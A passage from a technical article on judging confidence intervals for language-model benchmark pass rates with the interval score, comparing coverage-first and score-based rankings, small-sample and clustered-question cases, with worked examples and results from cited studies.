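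*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (Hofer and Held, 2022) used the score to judge confidence intervals for fixed pass rates. It attributes the absence of paradoxes to propriety, but propriety doesn't directly explain this, because it concerns an outcome drawn from a distribution and a fixed pass rate isn't drawn from one. The paper acknowledges that using the score for confidence intervals still needs more theoretical justification.

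### Averaging over possible pass rates

Part of that justification comes from averaging the expected score over many possible pass rates. Give each possible pass rate p a weight w(p), with the weights adding up to 1. The average score of a procedure is then

sum over p of w(p) × [sum over data of P(data | p) × S(interval for those data; p)].

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so we can group the terms by data set, such as 80 right answers out of 100. Within a group, the evaluator reports the same interval in every term, and each pass rate counts in proportion to w(p) × P(data | p). By Bayes' theorem, these products are proportional to the posterior distribution, which is what someone would believe after seeing the data if she had started from the weights w(p). This is the forecaster's problem from the previous section, with the posterior in place of her belief about a future outcome,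 so the best interval is the equal-tailed interval of the posterior.

Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, state this result for a loss equal to the distance by which the interval misses the truth plus α times its half-width. This loss is the interval score multiplied by α/2. They interpret α as an exchange rate, so someone who uses 95% intervals would accept 20 extra points of half-width to bring the interval one point closer to the truth. In their account, the 95% expresses how much that person values precision, and it doesn't involve repeated sampling.

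The averaged score does reward coverage averaged over pass rates. If the pass rates of many models were distributed like the weights, the best intervals would contain 95% of those pass rates. For a particular pass rate, however, the score doesn't guarantee any level of coverage. The evaluator from the first section, who had seen related models pass 75% of 300 similar questions, in effect gives most weight to pass rates near 75%. The table compares her intervals with the usual ones, which use only the 100 new answers.

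| True pass rate | Her expected score | Her coverage | Expected score of the usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.5 | over 99.9% | 21 |
| 88% | 236 | 0% | 16 |

Whoever runs the comparison can therefore make either method win by choosing which pass rates to include and how often, and spreading the weights evenly is also a choice. Hofer and Held found that the recommended interval changed when they gave more weight to very low and very high proportions. A comparison needs to state its weighting, which should ideally reflect the pass rates of the models people actually test.

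### A 95% bar from five values

Even if two procedures perform equally well at every pass rate, the one with the better score may have the wrong coverage. This happens when the evaluator has to estimate the standard error from few values, for example because she averages five runs of a benchmark or has questions from only five code repositories. In the first section's example, the score on the same 100 questions varied by 2.2 points from run to run, so the average of five runs has a true standard error of 1 point. But she has to estimate it from the spread of her five values, which may by chance be much too small or too large.

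If the values follow a normal distribution, the usual 95% interval extends 2.78 estimated standard errors on either side of the average. The multiplier is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of values. This interval has exactly 95% coverage whatever the true mean and standard deviation are, so it is correct by the coverage standard.

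To find the multiplier k with the best expected score, let W be the estimated standard error divided by the true one, and let Z be the error of the average in true standard errors. Z has a standard normal distribution and is independent of W. In units of the true standard error, the interval's half-width is kW, and the expected score is

2k E[W] + 80 E[max(Z − kW, 0)].

Raising k slightly, by ε, adds 2ε E[W] to the expected width. It also reduces the penalty by 80εW in each sample where Z is greater than kW, and by nothing in the others. The two effects balance when

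E[W, counted only where Z > kW] = E[W]/40.

If W were always 1, the condition would be that the truth lies beyond each end in 2.5% of samples, as before. Here each sample counts in proportion to its W, so misses must make up 5% of the samples after weighting by width. Wide intervals count for more and seldom miss, so the unweighted share of misses must be above 5%.

The quantity V = 4W² follows a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, whose density is proportional to V × e^(−V/2). Weighting by W multiplies the density by √V, which turns it into a chi-squared distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Under the weighted distribution, Z/√(V/5) therefore follows a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, whose 97.5% quantile is 2.571. Since kW = k√(5/4) × √(V/5), the condition becomes k√(5/4) = 2.571, and

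k = 2.571 × √(4/5) = 2.30.

| Multiplier | Coverage | Expected width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 (normal curve) | 87.8% | 3.68 | 2.41 | 6.10 |
| 2.30 (best score) | 91.7% | 4.32 | 1.60 | 5.92 |
| 2.78 (exact 95%) | 95.0% | 5.22 | 0.93 | 6.15 |

Every figure except coverage is in true standard errors, which equal points in the example. The exact interval has the worst score of the three. An evaluator who wrongly uses 1.96, as if she knew the standard error, gets a slightly better expected score than one who uses the correct multiplier, even though her error bars miss the pass rate 12% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery's condition of equal nominal coverage doesn't prevent this, because all three intervals would be labeled "95%".

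The earlier averaged result still holds. If we put ordinary weights on the possible standard deviations, the best interval uses them to correct the estimate, widening the bar when five values are suspiciously close together, and its average coverage is 95%. The multiplier of 2.30 is best only among rules that apply the same multiple to every estimate, which is how people normally calculate error bars. Weighting the standard deviations σ in proportion to 1/σ leads to 2.78, and weighting them by 1/σ² leads to 2.30. Both sets of weights have an infinite total, so we can't use the averaging argument to choose between them. We can choose 2.30 by direct calculation, because it has the lower expected score at every mean and standard deviation.

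The problem shrinks quickly as the number of values grows. For n values, the best multiplier is the t quantile with n degrees of freedom times √((n − 1)/n). Its coverage is 93.6% for ten values, 94.6% for thirty and 94.9% for a hundred. With ten values, the exact interval also scores slightly better than the one with 1.96 (5.24 against 5.25). For a benchmark of several hundred independent questions, the best-scoring interval is practically the exact 95% interval. But this depends on the number of independent pieces of evidence, so a thousand questions from five repositories are closer to the five-value case. An evaluator who tuned her method to the interval score there would label intervals "95%" when their coverage is about 92%.

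The differences in score are also small. Using 2.78 gives a score only 4% worse than the optimum, so an evaluator can have exact coverage with little loss in score. The danger is that readers will mistake a ranking of methods by interval score for a ranking by coverage.

### The case for coverage first

Many statisticians would go further and say that an interval should first achieve its stated coverage and only then be as narrow as possible. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) presents much of this argument, objecting that the interval score can rank a method with poor coverage first. This happens in a simulation with 10,000 samples of ten values from an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed. Most of the methods are versions of the bootstrap t, which reweights the data at random many times to estimate how far the average typically falls from the true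 mean, in units of its own standard error. The versions differ in how they draw the weights. These are some of the results for nominal 95% intervals.

| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap t, exponential weights | 89.4% | 1.23 | 1.90 |
| Student's t | 90.0% | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Bootstrap t, power weights | 94.0% | 1.62 | 1.98 |
| Bootstrap t, lognormal weights | 84.1% | 1.01 | 2.04 |
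| Bootstrap t, ordinary version | 94.2% | 1.87 | 2.22 |
| Bootstrap t, Poisson weights | 96.1% | 2.26 | 2.49 |

The best score goes to a method that misses more than twice as often as a 95% interval should, and a method with 84% coverage scores better than the ordinary version with 94%. The same effect appeared in the five-value case, but in this data even Student's t has less than 95% coverage. One possible fix is to score 95% intervals with the penalty for 99% intervals, which is 200 per unit of distance. In this simulation, the version with power weights and the Poisson version then tie for the best score. But this isn't a general solution, because evaluators who know their standard error well would score better by labeling 99% intervals as 95%.

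Researchers who put coverage first reject methods whose coverage is too low before comparing the rest. In a large simulation study that the bootstrap paper describes, L'Ecuyer and colleagues (2023) rejected any 95% method whose intervals contained the truth fewer than 927 times in 1,000. The error bar with the best score for five values would contain the truth an expected 917 times in 1,000, and would fail this test about six times out of seven.

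Scheipl (2026), in *Estimation and inference in penalized function-on-function regression with within-curve residual dependence*, states the objection most directly. He compares intervals for estimated curves and surfaces in 152 simulated settings and on nine real data sets, with the interval score as one of his measures. He writes that when the truth is fixed, the score rewards an accurate centre and a narrow width together and "is not a calibration criterion". A method whose estimates are usually close to the truth can understate its uncertainty and still score well, because its intervals miss by only a little. Scheipl therefore reads the score alongside coverage and width.

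Guaranteed coverage is attractive mainly because readers don't have to share anyone's weighting of possible pass rates. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to language models in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*. Their main example has 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, and the target is the success rate over all 4,400 runs. The evaluator can carry out only 1,100 of them. Cheng and colleagues call an interval honest if it contains the target at least 95% of the time for *every* possible set of outcomes, where the only randomness is in the choice of runs.

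If the evaluator sees one run of each task, her estimate is exactly right when all five runs of every task would agree. She can't know that they would, because tasks on which the runs split could produce the same observations. Her interval has to be wide to reflect that uncertainty, even when the estimate is perfect. If she assumed agreement and reported no error bar, she would get an interval score of zero, the best possible, whenever the runs did agree, despite having no evidence that they would. Cheng and colleagues instead use part of their run budget to run 220 tasks a second time, and use the number of disagreements to limit the possible error. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6% in width at the same guaranteed coverage.

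### What a coverage guarantee leaves open

Minimising width does not settle which interval to use. *Asymptotic optimality theory of confidence intervals of the mean* (2025) restates the classic result that, for a given sample size and level, no confidence interval has the smallest width in every case. An evaluator can shorten her bars for models near 80% by accepting longer ones at other pass rates, so she has to decide which pass rates matter most. Cheng and colleagues also make such a choice. They prove optimality for width when all runs of a task agree, and their method gains less when runs often disagree.

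*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) compares intervals that have at least 95% coverage at every pass rate with shorter ones that reach 95% only on average. Judging intervals by average coverage requires choosing how to weight the pass rates, as with the interval score.

Putting coverage first can even make the interval collapse to a point again. *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem* (Almudevar, 2026) analyses a standard puzzle in which rescuers look for a hatch at the centre of a stranded submarine. Two bubbles rise from random places along the hull. If the submarine is 10 metres long and the bubbles come up almost 10 metres apart, the hatch must be very near the midpoint between them. If they come up close together, the hatch could be almost 5 metres away on either side.

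Almudevar fixes the coverage and looks for the interval with the smallest expected width. For 95% coverage, the solution is to report the whole range of possible positions when the bubbles are at least 25 centimetres apart, and a single point when they are closer. The permitted 5% of misses then fall on the least informative observations, where a valid interval would be widest. He considers this defensible for a crew that wants to limit its search time, but surprising as a confidence interval. In the same puzzle, minimizing the expected interval score, with equal weight on all positions of the hatch, gives the central 95% of the possible range. That interval contains the hatch 95% of the time at every distance between the bubbles. The score and exact coverage agree here because the uncertainty of the estimate can be calculated exactly from the distance, whereas five benchmark runs give only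 a rough estimate of their own standard error.

How much the remaining conflict matters depends on how a miss affects the reader. Rice and colleagues argue that when someone wants to know the actual value, getting closer is always helpful, so a fixed penalty for every miss is implausible. An error bar that ends at 79.9% when the true pass rate is 80% misleads hardly anyone. They make an exception for yes-or-no decisions such as drug licensing, and some benchmarks are used for decisions of this kind. If a developer will release a model only when the whole interval lies above a threshold, a small miss can lead to the wrong decision just as a large one can, and the guaranteed error rate protects the reader.

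Gneiting and Raftery's condition can combine the two views if we apply it to the intervals' actual coverage instead of their claimed coverage. In a simulation, the researcher can adjust each method's multiplier until its intervals contain the true pass rate 95% of the time, and then compare the methods' scores. In the five-value example, this adjustment would make all three bars the same interval. Methods that still differ do so in where they centre their intervals, how well the widths follow the real uncertainty from sample to sample, or both.

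## Simulations and exact calculations with a known pass rate

A researcher who sets the true pass rate can calculate the coverage and expected interval score of any method. If the questions are independent, she doesn't need random numbers, because a benchmark of n questions has only n + 1 possible results, from 0 to n right answers. She finds the interval and its score for each result, then averages the scores, weighting each by the binomial probability of its result.

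### A perfect result on 20 questions

A model with a true pass rate of 95% gets every question right on a 20-question test 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. The textbook (Wald) interval then has a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0, so it runs from 100% to 100%. It misses the true rate by 5 percentage points and scores 40 × 5 = 200, or 2.0 with pass rates as proportions.

The Wilson interval doesn't shrink to zero width, because it uses a separate standard error for each candidate pass rate instead of one based on the observed rate. It contains every rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 100%, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/20). The lowest such rate is 20/(20 + 1.96²), or 83.9%. The interval from 83.9% to 100% contains the true rate, so its score is just its width, 16.1 points (0.16 as a proportion).

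The Clopper-Pearson interval excludes a pass rate only if a model with that rate would score at least as high as the observed result less than 2.5% of the time, or at least as low less than 2.5% of the time. A model with a pass rate of 83.2% would get 20 out of 20 2.5% of the time, so the interval for that result starts at 83.2%. Two popular Bayesian intervals run from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of the posterior distribution. With a uniform prior, which treats all pass rates as equally plausible in advance, the posterior after x right answers out of n is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0% and 100%, and gives Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). The arcsine Wald interval applies the textbook formula to arcsin √p, a scale on which the standard error hardly depends on the pass rate, and converts the endpoints back to pass rates.

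The last two columns of the table average over all 21 possible results for a true rate of 95%.

| Method | Interval after 20 out of 20 | Score of that interval | Coverage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100 to 100 | 200 | 64% | 84.1 |
| Wilson | 83.9 to 100 | 16.1 | 92% | 24.8 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 83.2 to 100 | 16.8 | 98% | 24.6 |
| Uniform prior | 83.9 to 99.9 | 16.0 | 92% | 25.3 |
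| Jeffreys prior | 88.3 to 100 | 11.7 | 98% | 21.0 |
| Arcsine Wald | 95.3 to 100 | 15.7 | 63% | 20.7 |

Perfect results contribute 72 of the Wald interval's 84 points. The arcsine interval has even lower coverage but the best expected score. After a perfect result, it is less than 5 points wide and misses the true rate by only 0.27 points, which adds a penalty of 11 points. Its score in that case is therefore slightly better than the Wilson interval's, even though the Wilson interval contains the true rate.

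Coverage at a single pass rate can mislead too. If the true rate were 95.3% instead of 95%, the arcsine interval would contain it after a perfect result, so its coverage would jump from 63% to 99%. Such jumps occur because the number of right answers is a whole number. Comparisons of methods therefore usually average over many pass rates.

### Hofer and Held's ranking of eleven intervals

Hofer and Held calculated the expected interval score of eleven kinds of 95% interval for samples of 10 to 100. Six of them are in the table. Of the other five, the Agresti-Coull interval adds two right and two wrong answers to the data before applying the textbook formula. The Rindskopf interval adds half a right answer and half a wrong one and works with the logarithm of the odds. The likelihood-ratio interval contains every pass rate under which the data are not much less probable than under the observed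 rate. The last two, called highest-posterior-density (HPD) intervals, are the shortest intervals with 95% posterior probability under the uniform and Jeffreys priors.

An ideal interval under the bell curve has an expected score of 4.68 standard errors, so its score is largest at a pass rate of 50%, where the standard error is largest. Most methods' scores vary with the pass rate in a similar way, which hides the differences between them. Hofer and Held therefore subtracted the ideal score from each method's score, then averaged the remainder over all pass rates in two ways. One average weights all rates equally. The other uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives 41% of the weight to rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 20% under equal weights. These are the rankings for samples of ten.

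| Place | Equal weights | More weight near 0% and 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform prior, equal-tailed | Jeffreys prior, equal-tailed |
| 2 | Wilson | Uniform prior, HPD |
| 3 | Agresti-Coull | Likelihood ratio |
| 4 | Uniform prior, HPD | Wilson |
| Last two | Arcsine Wald, Wald | Arcsine Wald, Wald |

Under each weighting, the Bayesian interval with the matching prior ranks first, as expected from the averaging argument in the previous section. The Wilson interval is in the top four under both weightings, and Hofer and Held favour it and the uniform HPD interval for good performance under both. The rankings hardly change between 10 and 100 observations. Adding together the scores of 90%, 95% and 99% intervals also changes them little, although under the Jeffreys weighting the Wilson interval then falls behind the equal-tailed uniform interval for samples of more than 15.

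A ranking doesn't show how far apart the intervals' scores are, but we can calculate the main part of the gap for the Wald interval. If all pass rates are equally likely, so are all 21 possible results on a 20-question test. After a perfect result, the true pass rate averages 21/22, or 95.5%, so the Wald interval's score averages 182. Together, perfect and zero results add 17 points to the Wald interval's overall average, compared with an average of about 41 for the ideal interval. With 100 questions, they add only 0.8 points, and the ideal interval's average is about 18. The choice of formula therefore matters much more for small benchmarks.

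Which interval scores best also depends on the pass rate. The Rindskopf and Agresti-Coull intervals score best at 50% but are among the worst near 0% and 100%, and the arcsine interval does the opposite. An evaluator who tests strong models on an easy benchmark should give little weight to results at 50%.

Hofer and Held point out that the interval score is proper only for equal-tailed intervals, while just two of the eleven methods produce intervals that are exactly equal-tailed. The others approach equal tails as the sample grows, but the comparison matters most for small samples. They suggest that confidence distributions, which combine the confidence intervals for all levels into one distribution, might help provide the missing theoretical justification by defining propriety for confidence intervals.

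### Disputes over coverage and the cost of exact intervals

Later work has not settled how to rank confidence intervals. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* notes that statisticians have no convention for how much extra width is acceptable in exchange for one more percentage point of coverage. The interval score does set a trade-off, but it weighs width against the distance of a miss rather than against coverage.

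*The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (2026), which compares intervals for two proportions, argues that only the actual coverage at each combination of true proportions can decide between methods. This standard would rightly count against the arcsine interval in the 20-question example. But it doesn't clearly settle the choice between the Wilson interval, with 92% coverage, and the Clopper-Pearson interval, with 98%, because that depends on whether falling short of 95% is worse than exceeding it.

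Thulin calculated that guaranteeing coverage makes the Clopper-Pearson interval wider, on average, than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals by about 1/n, which is 1 point for 100 questions and 5 points for 20. The difference hardly depends on the pass rate or the nominal level, but the approximation is less accurate for small benchmarks with pass rates near 0% or 100%. To get an interval 5 points wide, an evaluator needs about 40 more questions with the Clopper-Pearson method than with the Jeffreys prior. Thulin also found that the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is the lower end of the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior after removing one right answer from the data, and the upper end is that Bayesian interval's upper end after removing one wrong answer instead.

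The shorter intervals can also contain the true pass rate less often than intended. With 250 questions and true pass rates between 1% and 99%, coverage falls as low as 88% for the Jeffreys interval and about 93% for the Wilson interval. Even with 2,000 questions, both fall below 94% at some pass rates. These low points are usually close to 0% or 100%, where many current models score on older benchmarks. In the 20-question example, the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 2 points wider than the Wilson interval on average, but its average penalty is smaller by about the same amount, so the two have nearly equal expected interval scores.

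### Tests on simulated benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals on simulated benchmark results. The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the textbook interval relies. For the simplest case, independent questions, they drew 100 true pass rates evenly between 0% and 100% and generated 200 data sets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They compared the Wald, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and uniform-prior intervals, plus a bootstrap that resamples the questions 10,000 times and takes quantiles of the resulting pass rates. They measured coverage and width, but not the interval score.

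With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. Most of the shortfall comes from perfect and zero results, which produce an interval with no width that always misses the true rate. Since the pass rates are spread evenly, each of the 101 possible results is equally likely, so these two occur in about 2% of data sets. The shortfall is smaller at moderate pass rates. For a true rate of 80% and 100 questions, as in the running example, an exact calculation gives 93.3% coverage for the Wald interval and 94.1% for the Wilson interval.

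The Wald and bootstrap intervals were also inefficient, meaning wider than other methods' intervals with the same coverage. This comparison resembles the one at the end of the previous section, which first adjusts all methods to equal coverage. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals came close to their nominal levels at all sample sizes, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson or the uniform-prior interval.

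Those two also take the top two places in Hofer and Held's equal-weight ranking, where the Wald interval comes last. The Clopper-Pearson interval ranks between fifth and eighth for samples of ten. The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both spread the pass rates evenly, which guarantees that the uniform-prior interval has 95% coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the pass rates from narrower distributions, for example around 83%, the uniform-prior intervals were too wide on small benchmarks, though adding questions soon reduced the problem. They also repeated the test with pass rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%, using 3,000 data sets for each, and found much the same pattern.

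Zero-width intervals also occur with real models. Bowyer and colleagues found them among the Wald and bootstrap intervals they calculated for a 20-question test of tool use from the software company LangChain and for the 15 problems of the AIME 2025 II, a mathematics competition. Some of the Wald intervals also extended below 0% or above 100%.

They also simulated comparisons between two models. On small benchmarks, the textbook interval for the difference in pass rates had too little coverage, whether the models answered separate sets of questions or the same ones. Bayesian intervals did better in both cases. For the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of passing by the other's, the usual exact method guarantees coverage but can return an infinitely wide interval. This happened in 43.5% of the simulations with 3 questions and 1.9% of those with 100. A method that sometimes returns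 an infinite interval has an infinite expected interval score, so it would score worse than any method whose expected score is finite, even one with poor coverage. Their last test used the F1 score, a measure of classification that isn't a simple average. Bootstrap intervals again had too little coverage, while Bayesian ones stayed close to the nominal level.

### Clustered questions

In a further experiment, Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions. Each simulated model has an overall pass rate θ and a separate pass rate for each cluster, drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution. The cluster rates average θ, and they differ more when d is smaller. With a small d, the model tends to get nearly everything right in some clusters and nearly everything wrong in others.

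On small benchmarks, all the methods that ignored the clusters had too little coverage, as did the textbook interval with Miller's correction for clusters. Only a Bayesian interval based on a clustered model stayed close to its nominal coverage at all sample sizes. To calculate it, the program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their prior distributions and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed results. It then resamples the values of θ in proportion to these weights, and the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the resampled values are the ends of the interval.

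The Bayesian method had a considerable advantage because the simulated data came from the model it assumed. It still did well when Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions for θ, including the three fixed pass rates. But in the variants they describe, they always drew d from the method's prior, an exponential distribution with mean 1. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well the method does when an evaluator is wrong about how strongly benchmark questions cluster.

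In this model, the intraclass correlation ρ equals 1/(1 + d), which averages 0.60 under that prior. For clusters of ten questions, a ρ of 0.60 gives a design effect of 6.4, so the correct standard error is 2.5 times the ordinary one. Methods that ignore the clusters will therefore do badly. The failure of Miller's correction is more informative because it does allow for clusters. With only a few clusters, it has little data from which to estimate their effect.

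### Scoring intervals under cluster sampling

Bowyer and colleagues didn't score their clustered intervals, but public health researchers have done so for a similar problem. *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* (Wakefield, Jiang and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of young children who are dangerously thin in each of Zambia's 115 districts. The survey data cover several children in each of a sample of small neighbourhoods, which are the clusters. A district resembles a benchmark category whose questions come from one or two passages.

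The usual variance formula fails if a district has only one sampled cluster, or if all of its clusters have the same rate. This happened in 24 districts in the 2018 survey, mostly because the sample contained no affected children. The interval then shrinks to a point, just as the Wald interval does after a perfect result. To fix this, the researchers add an invented "phantom" cluster with the national average rate, so that the rates vary between clusters.

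They tested the remedy on 1,000 simulated surveys with a national rate of 4.2% and 30 children per cluster. They used 80% intervals, for which the interval score adds 10 points for each percentage point that the true rate lies outside the interval. If a district has a true rate of 4.2% but no cases in its sample, the interval from 0 to 0 scores 42. They compared three policies: making no changes, adding phantom clusters only in districts where the formula failed, and adding them in every district.

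All three policies had less than 80% coverage. Coverage was best when the researchers repaired only the failed districts, but the interval score was best when they added phantom clusters everywhere. Leaving all districts alone was worst on both measures, and most of the improvement in the score came from the failed districts.

The two measures give different results for districts where the formula already worked. An extra cluster there narrows the interval and pulls the estimate towards the national rate. In the simulation, this tends to make the estimate more accurate, because most districts have true rates between about 2.6% and 6.7%. The interval then misses more often, but usually by little. Scheipl objected to this behaviour. If some districts had been very different from the rest, the phantom clusters would have pulled their estimates further from the truth, and the policy might have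 scored worse. In a second simulation with many more clusters, all three policies came close to nominal coverage and had similar scores.

Both studies simulate clusters, but with very different degrees of similarity within them. In the Zambian simulation, neighbourhoods within a district differ so little that ρ is about 0.002. With ten observations per cluster, this would raise the standard error by less than 1%, while the average ρ in the benchmark simulation would raise it by 150%. An evaluator could ignore clusters if she relied on the first study, but they would be the main part of her calculation if she relied on the second. Neither set of assumptions came from benchmark results. To find out which is more accurate for a given benchmark, she needs real models' answers to its questions and a record of which questions belong to the same cluster.

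## Related questions: evidence from real benchmark results

Real benchmark results can show how similar a model's answers to related questions are. A researcher with a model's answers to thousands of questions can also draw many small benchmarks from that pool and check how often their intervals contain the known pass rate on the whole pool.

### Calculating a clustered standard error

Suppose the model with 80 right answers out of 100 was tested on ten passages with ten questions each. It got every question right on seven passages, and got 7, 3 and 0 right on the other three. To calculate the clustered standard error, the evaluator first subtracts the average score, 0.8, from each question's score, so a right answer becomes +0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. She then adds up these deviations within each passage. The totals are +2 for each of the seven perfect passages, and −1, −5 and −8 for the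 others.

The error in the overall score comes from the sum of these totals. If the passages are independent draws, their variances add, and each squared total is a rough estimate of one passage's variance. The squares add up to 7 × 4 + 1 + 25 + 64 = 118. She takes the square root and divides by the number of questions, which gives √118/100, or 10.9 points. The ordinary formula gives 4 points.

The squared deviations of the 100 individual questions add up to 16, which alone would give the ordinary standard error of 4 points. The remaining 102 is Miller's sum over pairs of questions on the same passage.

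An alternative to the clustered formula is to fit a statistical model in which each cluster has its own random shift up or down. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that the two approaches agree if questions are equally alike in every cluster. If some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't, the clustered formula still estimates the right variance, but the fitted model uses one compromise value for all passages.

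The clustered formula needs many clusters. If the model had got eight questions right on every passage, the deviations from the mean score would sum to zero within each of the ten passages, and the standard error would be zero. Even on average, the squared standard error from ten clusters of equal size is 10% too low, because the evaluator measures the deviations from the average of those same ten clusters.

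Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, where each cluster is one mathematics problem in ten languages. The last column gives our own estimate of ρ, the correlation within clusters, calculated from the ratio and the average cluster size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied ρ |
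|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

The estimates of ρ are rough where clusters differ in size, and the one for DROP is probably too high. Still, two reading tests can evidently differ a great deal. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H only three or four, but cluster size alone doesn't explain the gap. An evaluator therefore can't assume a standard correction for reading tests and needs the results for the specific benchmark.

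These measurements show that the two formulas disagree, but not that the larger standard error is right, because nobody knows the expected pass rate on all such passages.

### One hundred problems from ten templates

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) made that check possible by using the average pass rate over a large pool of problems as the target, with fixed weights for the three difficulty levels. The pool came from GSM-Symbolic, a school mathematics test whose templates each produce many variants of a problem. Qiu took 20 variants of each of 250 templates and had a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempt each of the 5,000 problems 64 times.

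For each of four designs, Qiu then drew 1,000 benchmarks of 100 problems from the pool. The designs had the same mix of difficulty levels and 16 attempts per problem, but they spread the 100 problems over different numbers of templates. The i.i.d. interval ignores the templates. The template bootstrap resamples whole templates from the drawn benchmark, much as the clustered standard error treats each cluster as one unit.

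| Design | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the i.i.d. interval | Coverage of the template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The i.i.d. intervals averaged between 13.4 and 13.8 points wide in every design. Their width depends on the number of problems and on how much the individual results vary, and neither changes much when problems share templates. But the score varied 3.5 times as much with ten templates as with a hundred, so with ten templates a difference of ten points between two models could easily be noise.

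The i.i.d. interval was slightly too wide in the first design because the pool is finite. Each draw used a large share of the templates, including 30 of the 50 at the hardest level, so the scores varied less than they would with an unlimited pool.

The template bootstrap did much better than the i.i.d. interval but still fell short with ten templates. The 40/30/30 split between difficulty levels leaves only three or four templates per level, which is too few to estimate how much templates differ. Qiu therefore estimated ρ from a pilot, a separate set of results on templates from 15 other original questions. The estimate was 0.74, which gives a widening factor of 2.77, as in the first section's example. Widening the i.i.d. interval by that factor raised its coverage to 93% on templates that were not in the pilot.

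### Scoring the two error bars

Qiu reports coverage but no interval scores, so we calculated the figures below ourselves. We assume that the observed pass rate is normally distributed around the target, with the standard deviation Qiu measured, and that every i.i.d. interval is 13.5 points wide.

With ten templates, the interval extends 6.75 points on each side, which is k = 6.75/9.24 = 0.73 standard deviations. The formula from the second section gives the average distance of a miss on one side:

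9.24 × [φ(0.73) − 0.73 × (1 − Φ(0.73))] = 9.24 × 0.136 = 1.25 points.

The misses on the two sides add up to an average of 2.51 points. At 40 per point, the expected penalty is about 100, and adding the width of 13.5 gives an expected score of about 114.

The widened interval is 13.5 × 2.77 = 37.4 points wide and extends 2.02 standard deviations on each side. Its misses average 0.07 points per side, so the expected penalty is only about 6 points, which brings the expected score to about 43. The table shows the same calculation for each design, along with the lowest expected score any fixed width could achieve, 4.68 standard deviations.

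| Design | i.i.d. interval | Widened interval | Best possible width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 13.9 | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 18.6 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 56 | 31 | 31 |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 114 | 43 | 43 |

The normal approximation seems adequate here, since the coverage it implies for the i.i.d. intervals (99%, 92%, 69% and 53%) is close to what Qiu measured.

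With ten or twenty templates, the better error bar has a clearly better interval score. With fifty, the i.i.d. interval scores slightly better, even though its coverage is only 92%. The widened interval is a little too wide for this finite pool.

A single benchmark result could easily mislead, even with ten templates. The i.i.d. interval scores better whenever the observed pass rate is within about 7.3 points of the target, which happens in 57% of draws. Its average score is worse because the penalties in the remaining draws are large.

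### Fresh clusters or the same ones

In these calculations, the target is the pass rate over all the templates. An evaluator without such a pool might instead score her interval against a second test, but the result then depends on where the new questions come from.

Suppose she tested the model on ten templates and now writes ten new variants of each. The templates that were hard for the model are still hard, so the second score will be close to the first. With ρ = 0.74, 26% of the variance is within templates. The i.i.d. standard error is 3.44 points, so the part due to the choice of variants and the randomness of the answers is 3.44 × √0.26 = 1.76 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1.76 × √2 = 2.5 points. If the second test instead uses ten fresh templates, the standard deviation of the difference is about 9.24 × √2 = 13.1 points. We can calculate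 the expected interval scores as before.

| Outcome used for scoring | Standard deviation of the gap (points) | i.i.d. interval | Widened interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate over all templates | 9.2 | 114 | 43 |
| 100 problems from ten fresh templates | 13.1 | 215 | 73 |
| 100 new variants of the same ten templates | 2.5 | 14 | 37 |

The ranking reverses in the last row. The i.i.d. interval would contain the second score 99% of the time, so an evaluator who repeated this check would conclude that her narrow error bars were excellent. She would be right if she only wanted to know how the model does on these ten templates. But the interval score can't show that the error bars are too narrow for school mathematics in general, because the outcome doesn't reflect the differences between templates.

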